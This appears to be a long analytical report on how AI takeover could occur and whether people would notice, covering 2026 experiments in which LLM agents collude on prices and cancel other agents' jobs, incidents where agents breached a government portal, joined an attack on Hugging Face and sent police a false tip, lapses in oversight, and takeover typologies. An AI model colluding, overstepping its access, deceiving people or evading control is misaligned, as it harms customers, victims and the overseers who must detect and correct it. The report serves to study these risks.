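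Groups of five can still collude, however. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms run by GPT-4 chose how much to produce instead of what to charge, and average prices ended up 12% to 32% above the competitive level. The four largest firms, with 95% of the market, held back production, while the smallest produced more than it would have under normal competition. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that automatically improved prompts made collusion more stable and that agents continued to collude in new markets.

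These agents cooperated to earn money for the firms they represented, at the expense of customers. The experiments therefore support the claim that AIs can work together against some people's interests without plotting to do so, but they don't show that the AIs wanted anything for themselves.

Other experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the version used in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. All six models tested consistently defected when they played such games once.

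Contracts and trusted mediators restored cooperation most effectively. For example, a contract might require anyone who defects against a cooperator to transfer 2 points to them. The defector would then get 1 point instead of 3, and the cooperator 2 instead of 0, so cooperating would be the better choice whatever the other player did. Repeating the game also helped, but much less if the partners kept changing. Cooperation under these arrangements increased when the researchers simulated selection for the highest-earning strategies. Competition between AIs might therefore strengthen their cooperation, provided that something enforces their contracts, which at first would probably be human courts and companies.

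Other experiments found much more cooperation without any contract. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), four leading Anthropic models cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time, and two small OpenAI models between 1.5% and 6.3%. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. The company that trained a model explained more of the variation in cooperation than the model's size or reasoning ability. The results may differ from those of *CoopEval* partly because *CoopEval*'s instructions gave its agents selfish goals.

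Models also differ in how reliably they keep promises. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) found that in a game about contributing to a common fund, Claude agents always cooperated even without a manager or communication, while Qwen agents never did. When the agents could talk, Qwen broke 13.3% of its 143 explicit promises. A community of AIs from several companies would probably contain both reliable and unreliable partners.

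Some of this cooperation looks more like habit than strategy. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) used a game in which players pay into a common fund to avoid a shared loss. Most models paid roughly their fair share even when there was no risk of a loss. Cooperation can also weaken when models see more of a game's history. In one game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), a model's cooperation rate fell from 87% with no record of earlier rounds to 25% with a record of 80 rounds, though another model cooperated almost every time regardless of the record's length. A secret alliance between AIs would need more reliable cooperation than this to last for years.

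### Favouring other AIs over people

The prisoner's dilemma results cannot show whether an AI would rather deal with another AI than with a person, because the AI had no choice of partner. *Worse Together*, in which agents shared a computing budget, comes somewhat closer to testing this. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. The GPT and Qwen agents evidently put their own tasks ahead of their fellow AIs. But every job also belonged to a person, so the experiment cannot separate loyalty to AIs from loyalty to users.

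A more direct test would offer an agent the same deal from a person and from another AI, at the same price and speed. If the agent chose the AI much more than half the time, that would suggest a real preference for dealing with AIs. The experimenters could then make the person slower and measure how much business moved to the AI. Hall's scenario needs only this second effect, which ordinary cost-cutting could produce.

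Agents can also cooperate in large numbers without central direction from people. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately exchanged messages in July 2026, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. This is stronger evidence of spontaneous cooperation than any of the games. Agents of the same general kind often fail to share a budget or a calendar, so groups can evidently coordinate badly on many tasks and still cooperate well enough on one to do serious harm.

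However, agents can cooperate on a task without sharing an aim of gaining power. Such agents have no further reason to help one another once the task is over, whereas a takeover would require them to keep cooperating across many tasks and while working for different owners. Researchers could look for a shared aim of gaining power by offering cooperating agents money, computing power or access that their task doesn't require, then checking whether the agents take it and share it after the task ends.

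## Records of what outsiders learned and when

Researchers running an experiment watch AI agents for a particular behaviour, but outside experiments somebody first has to notice that something has happened. The incidents and inspections of 2026 left dated records, which help to test the detectability assumption.

### Three things people might miss

People could miss a rise in capability inside a company, harmful intent or action by an AI system, or a slow loss of human influence. A hidden rise in capability matters most for a hardware overhang or an intelligence explosion, and less for a speed explosion, which needs new factories. Hidden intent matters in a slower individual takeoff or a deliberate alliance of AI systems, since both would take time to prepare. A slow loss of influence is central to the gradual shift of power and to a collective takeoff through trade, and neither requires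 anyone to hide anything.

### Signs visible from outside

Data centres are the easiest sign to follow. They are large, need a lot of electricity and take a long time to build, so outsiders can roughly estimate how many chips a company will have before it switches them on.

Public benchmark scores come closer to measuring capability itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every 8 months (a 2.8-fold increase a year), and in February 2026 that it doubled every 4.7 months (a 5.9-fold increase a year). Two newer models then exceeded both trends. But AISI's longest task takes a person 12 hours. Without a limit on how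 much text they may process, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a length, so these tests cannot show how large the next jump is.

A model also has no public score until its developer publishes one or lets outsiders test it. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports that in late September, OpenAI said it was holding back a version of its Astra model that had failed safety evaluations. Outsiders knew about that version only because the company told them.

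Gains from algorithms are harder to see than either chips or scores. Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves range from about 2.5-fold to sixfold a year. Suppose two companies have identical data centres and improve at these two rates. After two years, the faster one gets

(6 / 2.5)² ≈ 5.8

times as much out of the same chips, and somebody who counts chips could not tell the companies apart. Outsiders who overestimate the compute behind a particular model, as Kaplan says they usually have for Claude, will also give its algorithms too little credit.

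### Evaluators inside the companies

To see such gains early, outsiders have to look inside the company. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study of AI agents used within the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the study, which covered only one month. METR's later assessment of Anthropic appeared in November 2026, about a year after the company's progress had begun to accelerate, and much of its evidence was redacted.

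Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to longer visits. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms for METR. OpenAI chose four organisations, including Apollo Research, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms Apollo accepted.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
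| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages; OpenAI must approve or hear about substantive talks with staff |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

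METR has broad access, but it is barred from seeing details of model architecture, one possible source of a sudden gain in efficiency. Because METR can use internal systems, it might still notice such a gain without learning its cause. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it. Other evaluators get less, and SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the part of Anthropic's risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

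Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, thinks the agreements fall well short of that. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Von Arx points out that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, who can often identify things an evaluator has overlooked. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

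Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a new model did a month of research overnight. If OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could tell readers that OpenAI had declined and how that limited its conclusions, but readers probably wouldn't know what had been left out.

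Employees may also hesitate to talk. OpenAI fired three people in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, and one says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this account. Whichever account is correct, the dismissals could discourage the informal warnings that make an on-site evaluator useful.

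Even with better access, evaluators' findings would be hard to interpret. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), says it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative about behaviour outside the tested settings. Embedded evaluators should still shorten the time when only a company's staff know about a jump in capability, but only at companies that invite them, and only if they can warn somebody before their reports are finished.

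### When systems acted and when people found out

Companies have recorded several cases of an AI system acting on a real website or computer system without permission. The dates in the table are in 2026, and those for the Medicare portal breach are in Australian time.

| Incident | Occurred | Developer found it | Affected party told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to an outside system | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
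| An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip about a murder | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | By 9 October |

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the second case from emails and messages released by the Australian government. An internal agent without the safeguards of public models was researching medical spending when it retrieved public and non-public files from the portal. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, at most 54 days later, but took another 29 days to tell the agency responsible, Services Australia, for a total of 83 days. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts one more day because it uses the US date of the breach, 18 June.

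The information then moved slowly inside the government. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. They did not confirm the vulnerability until 15 September. They rated the impact as low and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September. The agency's head of information security also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides agreed. The public therefore learned of the breach two weeks after the agency did.

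OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for both the breach and the response to it. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, so the direct harm seems to have been small. But Services Australia did not itself notice the intrusion, which is more worrying for detectability. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why the agency missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

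Philadelphia's police received the false tip directly, but they didn't notice either. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that they found it in their website's records, marked as spam, after Anthropic told them about it. The spam label kept investigators from wasting time on the tip, but it also meant nobody had reason to ask who had written it. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the police calling the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

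AISI was much quicker to report that it had lost control of Anthropic and OpenAI models during its own tests between 25 and 28 July. It published a 35-page report within a week of discovering the problem, according to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*. AISI only had to investigate one recent set of tests, whereas the companies were searching through months of old records, but its example shows that long delays are avoidable.

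These records all describe actions, and intent is harder to establish. Anthropic's investigation of its four incidents found that the models had discounted evidence that they were on the live internet and were willing to take potentially harmful actions to complete a task. That differs from seeking power, but an investigator has to infer the difference from what a model did and wrote. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

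### What a reporting deadline can change

From January 2027, New York will require large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California already requires reports within 15 days. Both periods start when the developer learns of the incident, so they limit only the second part of the total delay:

total delay = time until discovery + time from discovery to report.

The next table applies each limit to the two best-documented cases, assuming that the developer reports on the last permitted day or the day it actually reported, whichever is earlier.

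| | Days until discovery | Days from discovery to notice | Actual total | Total with 15-day limit | Total with 72-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 54 | 29 | 83 | 69 | 57 |
| Police tip | 72 | 9 | 81 | 81 | 75 |

California's limit would have made no difference to the police tip, because Anthropic reported the tip nine days after finding it. Under the 72-hour limit, the report would have come only six days sooner. This comparison also favors the laws, because neither incident was clearly serious enough to fall under them and the reports go to state authorities, not to the victim.

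A reporting deadline that starts at discovery cannot help with an incident nobody has noticed. It could even make a company less eager to search, since every incident it finds creates a duty to report. A rule that also required regular searches would avoid this problem. Suppose a developer searched its records every 30 days and reported each incident three days after finding it. Incidents would be reported an average of 18 days after they occurred if each search found everything, or 48 days if each search found only half of the incidents still hidden.

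Reporting deadlines are more useful when a company knows about an incident and keeps quiet. OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites until journalists reported it, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. On 16 September, the company published a voluntary reporting framework with six incident reports, which did not include the Medicare breach. The framework has a "Slow Track" for cases that affect third parties. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told an Australian inquiry that it is better to inform people "even with partial information" and that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

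An 83-day delay matters more in a faster takeoff. Hall's community of AIs, which doubles about every seven months, would grow by about 30% in that time. In Forethought's rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months. If a millionfold improvement took six months at a steady pace, software would become twice as good about every nine days, and more than 500 times better before the first email arrived. In a gradual shift lasting decades, 83 days would hardly matter.

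### Incidents nobody has found

The records contain only incidents that somebody found, so they cannot show how many took place, and they probably make the typical delay look shorter than it is. Suppose developers discover half of incidents after two months and the other half after 20. A record of one year's incidents, compiled at the end of that year, would contain only cases with a two-month delay, although the true average is 11 months.

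The dates also reflect when companies started looking. Anthropic and OpenAI both began to search their old records after the Hugging Face attack in July. In August they found both the January incident, which had stayed hidden for about seven months, and the Medicare breach, which had stayed hidden for less than two. Without the attack, both might have stayed hidden much longer. The delays therefore don't imply a fixed chance of discovery per week.

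A search can miss incidents even when a company knows what it is looking for. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test sessions and found three incidents. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the review had left out a batch of affected transcripts, which contained the fourth. Stan (2026), *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, gives the size of the wider search in its title, which works out to one relevant case per 120 million transcripts. A person reading one transcript a minute without a break would need about 915 years to read them. Software has to do most of the screening, and if it wrongly flagged one transcript in 10,000, people would have about 48,000 false alarms to check.

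Anthropic found the police tip on 28 September, after it had published those results. The tip came from a different kind of test, in which Claude performed example tasks on random web pages. A search for intrusions during cybersecurity tests could easily miss such a tip.

The sample is probably also biased towards clumsy behaviour. Kwon described the Australian breaches as accidental and "not super sophisticated". A system that deliberately hid its actions would be less likely to appear in the records, so the absence of successful plots there is only weak evidence that none took place. It is still some evidence, because the searches were large and a system that plotted often would probably have made mistakes.

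Other evidence suggests that the public record is incomplete. In a lawsuit described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" at OpenAI. The number depends on what counts as a loss of control. OpenAI is extending its review back to November 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests, although it thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low".

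Records like these would not show a slow loss of human influence. An incident report needs a date, a system that did something wrong and someone it affected. If an agency gradually stopped questioning an AI system's advice, every decision might be lawful and every transcript harmless. Noticing the change would require a record of which decisions people still made themselves.

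## Observations of decisions handed to AI systems

Surveys and usage logs come closest to a record of which decisions people still make themselves. But most of them measure how often people use AI, and people can use it often without handing over any decisions.

### Four stages of delegation

A bank that lends to small businesses could hand its lending over to AI in four stages:

- AI use: loan officers ask an AI system to summarise applications or check their sums.
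- AI doing the work: the system writes the whole assessment, and an officer reads it and decides.
- AI making the decision: the system approves or rejects loans, and people look at a sample afterwards.
- No way back: nobody at the bank can assess a loan any more, and switching the system off would cost the bank most of its customers.

Only the last stage is a loss of control, and the gradual scenario happens only if many important institutions reach it. The bank would give the same answer at every stage to a survey asking whether it uses AI.

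Official procedures can also mislead about who decides, since an officer who signs assessments without reading them has in effect left the decision to AI. If none of its officers could write an assessment without the system, the bank could become unable to stop using it, even while they still made every decision.

### What firms report

The broadest figures measure AI use. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, and 20% to 23% expected to use it six months later. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which draws on a supplement to the same Census Bureau survey, puts use at 18% of firms around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of workers. This implies that firms with AI have on average about twice as many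 workers as firms without it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) also includes a survey of individuals, in which about 41% reported using generative AI for work.

So AI use in the United States at the end of 2025 was 18%, 32% or 41%, depending on the unit. Comparisons over time are also difficult because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, and now it asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Part of any rise across that date could come from the new wording.

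Data on AI doing the work come mostly from AI companies. In a 2025 Anthropic study, employees estimated that they used Claude in 60% of their work. But they could fully delegate only up to 20% of their tasks, according to *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025), which gives the sample as 132 engineers.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the balance had shifted a year later, and by August 2026 AI agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. If that output doubled, reading it would take the whole week, and after another doubling they could read at most half of it. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor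 the agents, so their supervision increasingly depends on software.

The same study offers an early hint of how it could become harder to return work from AI to people. After early 2025, juniors fell from 21% to 14% of Anthropic's technical staff and from 27% to 9% of its technical hires, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. If juniors learn the work by doing it, fewer juniors now means fewer people later who could do it unaided. However, Anthropic tripled in size in a year, so this is a falling share of a growing workforce, and the company is a poor guide to the wider economy. Wilmers and colleagues present the decline as a possible leading indicator.

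### Who decides when agents work

For its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) used a classifier to rate how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, a tool for longer independent tasks, than in ordinary chat and the company's office product. About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more of the same task to Claude Code. For example, producing a blog post or article took a median of 13 rounds of discussion in chat, but one instruction in Claude Code.

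People still mostly hand AI systems work to carry out. A user who asks Claude for a website leaves it hundreds of small choices, but can look at the result and reject it.

The report also links usage to a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. The people who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, and they reported learning as much as everyone else. Anthropic warns that these are self-assessments and do not rule out a loss of skill. The sample is also far from representative, since computing and mathematical jobs make up about 30% of it but 4% of US employment.

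Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the best data on whether people could step in, covering late 2025 and early 2026. In a sample of 998,481 actions that agents took through software tools, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions, looked irreversible. People were involved less often in the hardest tasks (67%) than in the simplest (87%).

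Anthropic also found that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action about 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence of careful oversight. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Judging the oversight would also require knowing how many serious mistakes users did not interrupt.

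These figures describe single actions by one company's models, and Claude classified them. An irreversible action is also different from an irreversible delegation. A company can't unsend an email to a customer, but it can stop letting AI send emails. A company might also be able to undo every action its agents took but be unable to manage without them.

### Government and the armed forces

Government decisions matter more to the gradual scenario than blog posts do, but comparable public figures for them are hard to find. Even less is public about the armed forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes command software from defence contractors that automatically assigns tasks to drones and proposes "kill chains", the sequences of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The US Department of Defense wants AI to organise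 and analyse information for commanders "with increasing speed and autonomy", and its strategy includes connecting nuclear command and control to the same network.

A system that proposes an attack does the work and leaves the decision to a commander, but whether the commander really decides depends on how often they reject proposals and how long they have to consider each one. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, has recommended that the department develop a framework to measure progress on the programme, which suggests that even basic measures are missing. Fujimoto and Benz add that outsiders would struggle to check. Inspectors could tell two identical-looking Soviet missiles apart by measuring neutrons, but no comparable test shows what an AI system will do.

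### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Individuals can hand over decisions too. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) was the first large attempt to measure how often this harms them. The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. Transcripts rarely reveal someone's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm.

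The study covered 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For moderate and severe cases, the stronger model also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user's regret about sending a message that Claude had written.

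| Potential harm | What it means | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The conversation could lead the user to false beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to the AI | 0.01% to 0.1% | None detected |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

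Severe cases are rare, but out of 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential for reality distortion. In some severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were under organised surveillance. In others, users asked what to say to a partner, sent Claude's text word for word and came back for the next message. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the harms, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

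Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more positively than average, as well as those in which they had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell below average when people had acted on Claude's advice in ways that went against their values, since many of them expressed regret. Because people cannot complain about a distortion they have not noticed, a company that trained its models mainly on ratings could reinforce the problem.

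Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. A shift towards riskier topics explains only part of this, because the rates also rose within those topics. The researchers do not attribute the rise to any one cause, because the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

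Rates this low are sensitive to small errors. The classifier's ratings fell within one severity level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but if it wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. Undercounting is also likely, because the filter lost about a tenth of the relevant conversations and someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so. The data cover one company's product and treat each conversation in isolation.

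The study is less closely connected to the gradual scenario than its title suggests. Sharma and colleagues do not count a lost skill as disempowering unless a person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values. A ministry whose staff understood their software perfectly but could no longer work without it might have no situationally disempowered employees. Conversely, someone who lets Claude write their love letters may count as disempowered but can usually stop at any time. Situational and gradual disempowerment would be linked if teams of people and AI outcompeted people working alone and produced work that reflected human values less well. The researchers suggest this could happen before AI replaces people outright, but conversations alone cannot show whether it is happening.

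### Driverless cars on the freeway

Driverless taxis have reached the stage where AI makes the decision, because nobody in the car is driving. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began freeway rides in California in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). It paused them in May 2026 after its cars drove into closed construction zones, recalled about 3,800 cars in June, and resumed freeway rides in July.

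Waymo's corrections did not prevent further incidents. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, describes two in November. On the 5th, three cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101, and on the 6th another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On the 11th, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company stopped its freeway rides in other states as well. It continued to serve city streets, where it says it provides over half a million trips a week, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

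Five days after the second incident, California took back a decision it had given to AI. The state acted quickly partly because the failure was easy to see. It happened on a public road in front of police, and a video of it spread widely. By contrast, a bank's AI could turn down good applicants for years without causing a visible incident.

The DMV also had the legal power to act. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* explains that regulations adopted in 2026 let the department restrict part of a company's operations, so it did not have to either tolerate the danger or close the whole service. The rules also require companies to give emergency workers a way to override a car manually and to clear their fleets from an area within two minutes of an official order, though some provisions take effect gradually.

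Most importantly, California could manage without the cars. Human drivers still carry most people, and Waymo could continue freeway tests with specialists at the wheel. If robotaxis provided 5% of a city's taxi rides and the city banned them, human drivers would have to do about 5% more work. If robotaxis provided 95%, the remaining drivers would have to do 20 times as much, and a ban would strand most passengers until the city found and trained more drivers.

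Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, cites Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The DMV still acted on a specific, repeated fault rather than defer to this average record.

Control was weaker on the road. Freedom Bunker reports that several officers had to block the car with their own vehicles. Taking decisions back from an AI system would be much harder if people had no time to intervene, as in missile defence, or if a rival kept using the same technology. An army that switched off its targeting software during a war might lose the war, whereas California loses little if Arizona's taxis are faster. Taking decisions back would also be harder if thousands of organisations ran their own copies of a system, because no single permit would cover them all.

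### Resistance in schools, courts and elections

Critics of the accounts of gradual disempowerment said they leave out public resistance, and there was a good deal of it in 2026. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026) reported that the two largest US school districts announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI in September. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Schools are well placed to restrict AI because their teachers taught without it until recently.

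CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* reports that the union is challenging regulations that let companies seek permits for heavy driverless trucks. The same package of regulations gave the DMV its power over Waymo's freeway service, so California made automation both easier to expand and easier to reverse.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. It has not become law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, after candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but strong AI legislation had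 become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

This evidence counts against any version of the gradual scenario in which people barely notice or object. It is weaker evidence about whether resistance can still succeed once people no longer do most of the work. Most of the campaigns were also about jobs, children and bills, and few about who makes decisions in banks or ministries. A better test would be whether restrictions survive once they have clear disadvantages, for example if schools in neighbouring districts got better results with AI.

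### The dispute over handing over authority

In late November, AI companies began arguing publicly about whether humans or AI should make decisions. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises the Axios report that started the argument. Citing unnamed sources, Axios said that some Anthropic employees associated with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that humanity will and should safely hand over authority to superintelligent AI instead of fighting to keep it. Anthropic disputed this, and a spokesperson replied that Amodei had consistently supported human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

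Rivals had already taken the opposite position in public. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, rejecting a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman saying even a cure for cancer would be a terrible bargain if people lost all control over their future. It also quotes Amodei telling The New York Times in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI.

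Amodei called the claim that he wanted people to surrender their free will "absurd". In the extract in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he argues that the case against autocracy applies equally to government by AI, and that people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination even if AI made better or faster decisions. He distinguishes this from using AI for particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

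That distinction makes his February remark consistent with his November one, but it does not answer the gradual argument. Approving a loan is a task, but if every bank left loan decisions to AI and none could take them back, AI would decide which businesses a country has, even though nobody had voted to let it govern. The important question is whether people can still reverse the delegation, and the three companies' public positions hardly differ on it. All of them sell systems that do more and more tasks, and none openly defends giving AI political authority.

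### Automation, dependence or loss of control

Most of these observations show ordinary automation. Firms use AI, people check much of what it does, and California could remove it from a road within days. There are signs of growing dependence at Anthropic, where agents produce more than employees can comfortably read, and among the small number of Claude users who say they cannot get through a day without it. No institution in the data tried to take a decision back from AI and failed, but hardly any have tried, so this is only modest evidence that institutions could take decisions back.

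More data on how much institutions use AI would not establish whether they could go back to working without it. Suppose two agencies each let AI decide 60% of their cases, and each switches the system off for a week every year. One handles 90% of its usual caseload without it every time. The other handles 90% in the first year, 70% in the third and 35% in the fifth. Their usage figures are identical, but only the second agency is losing the ability to go back. The following measurements would help to distinguish these cases.

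| Measurement | Ordinary automation | Growing dependence | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service with the AI switched off | Slower, at a stable cost | Worse in each test | Essential work stops, and nobody can restore it in time |
| Staff who can do the task unaided | Enough to take over | Fewer each year | Too few to train others |
| Planted errors that reviewers catch | Most | A falling share | Few, and reviewers cannot correct them |
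| An order to withdraw the system | People carry it out promptly | Delays and growing exceptions | Nobody can enforce it |

The tests would have to last long enough to show whether enough staff are left to follow the procedure without the system. A month would show this, while an afternoon would show only whether staff remember the procedure.

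## Surveys and forecasts of which scenario is likely

None of the five scenarios has fully happened, so nobody can measure how often each one occurs. Researchers have instead asked specialists for their judgement or written detailed accounts of the future they expect.

### Seven stories of takeover

In 2021, Sam Clarke and Samuel Martin, partly inspired by Sotala's work, compared seven published stories of AI takeover. They define a takeover as a situation in which AI systems with goals that people would reject make the most consequential decisions about the future. The stories differ in whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one AI or many take control, and what the AIs are trying to achieve. The last column below matches each story to the five scenarios.

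| Story | Sudden jump | AIs in control | What they pursue | Nearest scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Yes | One | A badly chosen goal or an arbitrary one | Intelligence explosion |
| Flash economy | Yes | Several | Production | Collective takeoff |
| Production web | No | Many | Production | Collective takeoff |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | No | Many | Goals that are easy to measure | Gradual shift of power |
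| Another failure story | No | Many | Making the world look good to people | Gradual shift of power |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | No | Many | Unrelated goals that arose in training | Gradual shift, then seizure of power in a crisis |
| Soft takeoff to a decisive advantage | No | One | Either kind of bad goal | Gradual spread of AI, then individual takeoff |

The match is loose. Clarke and Martin do not separate the three mechanisms of individual takeoff, so there are no separate rows for a hardware overhang or a speed explosion. The last two stories begin like a gradual shift but end differently. The typology also includes the AIs' goals, which Sotala set aside.

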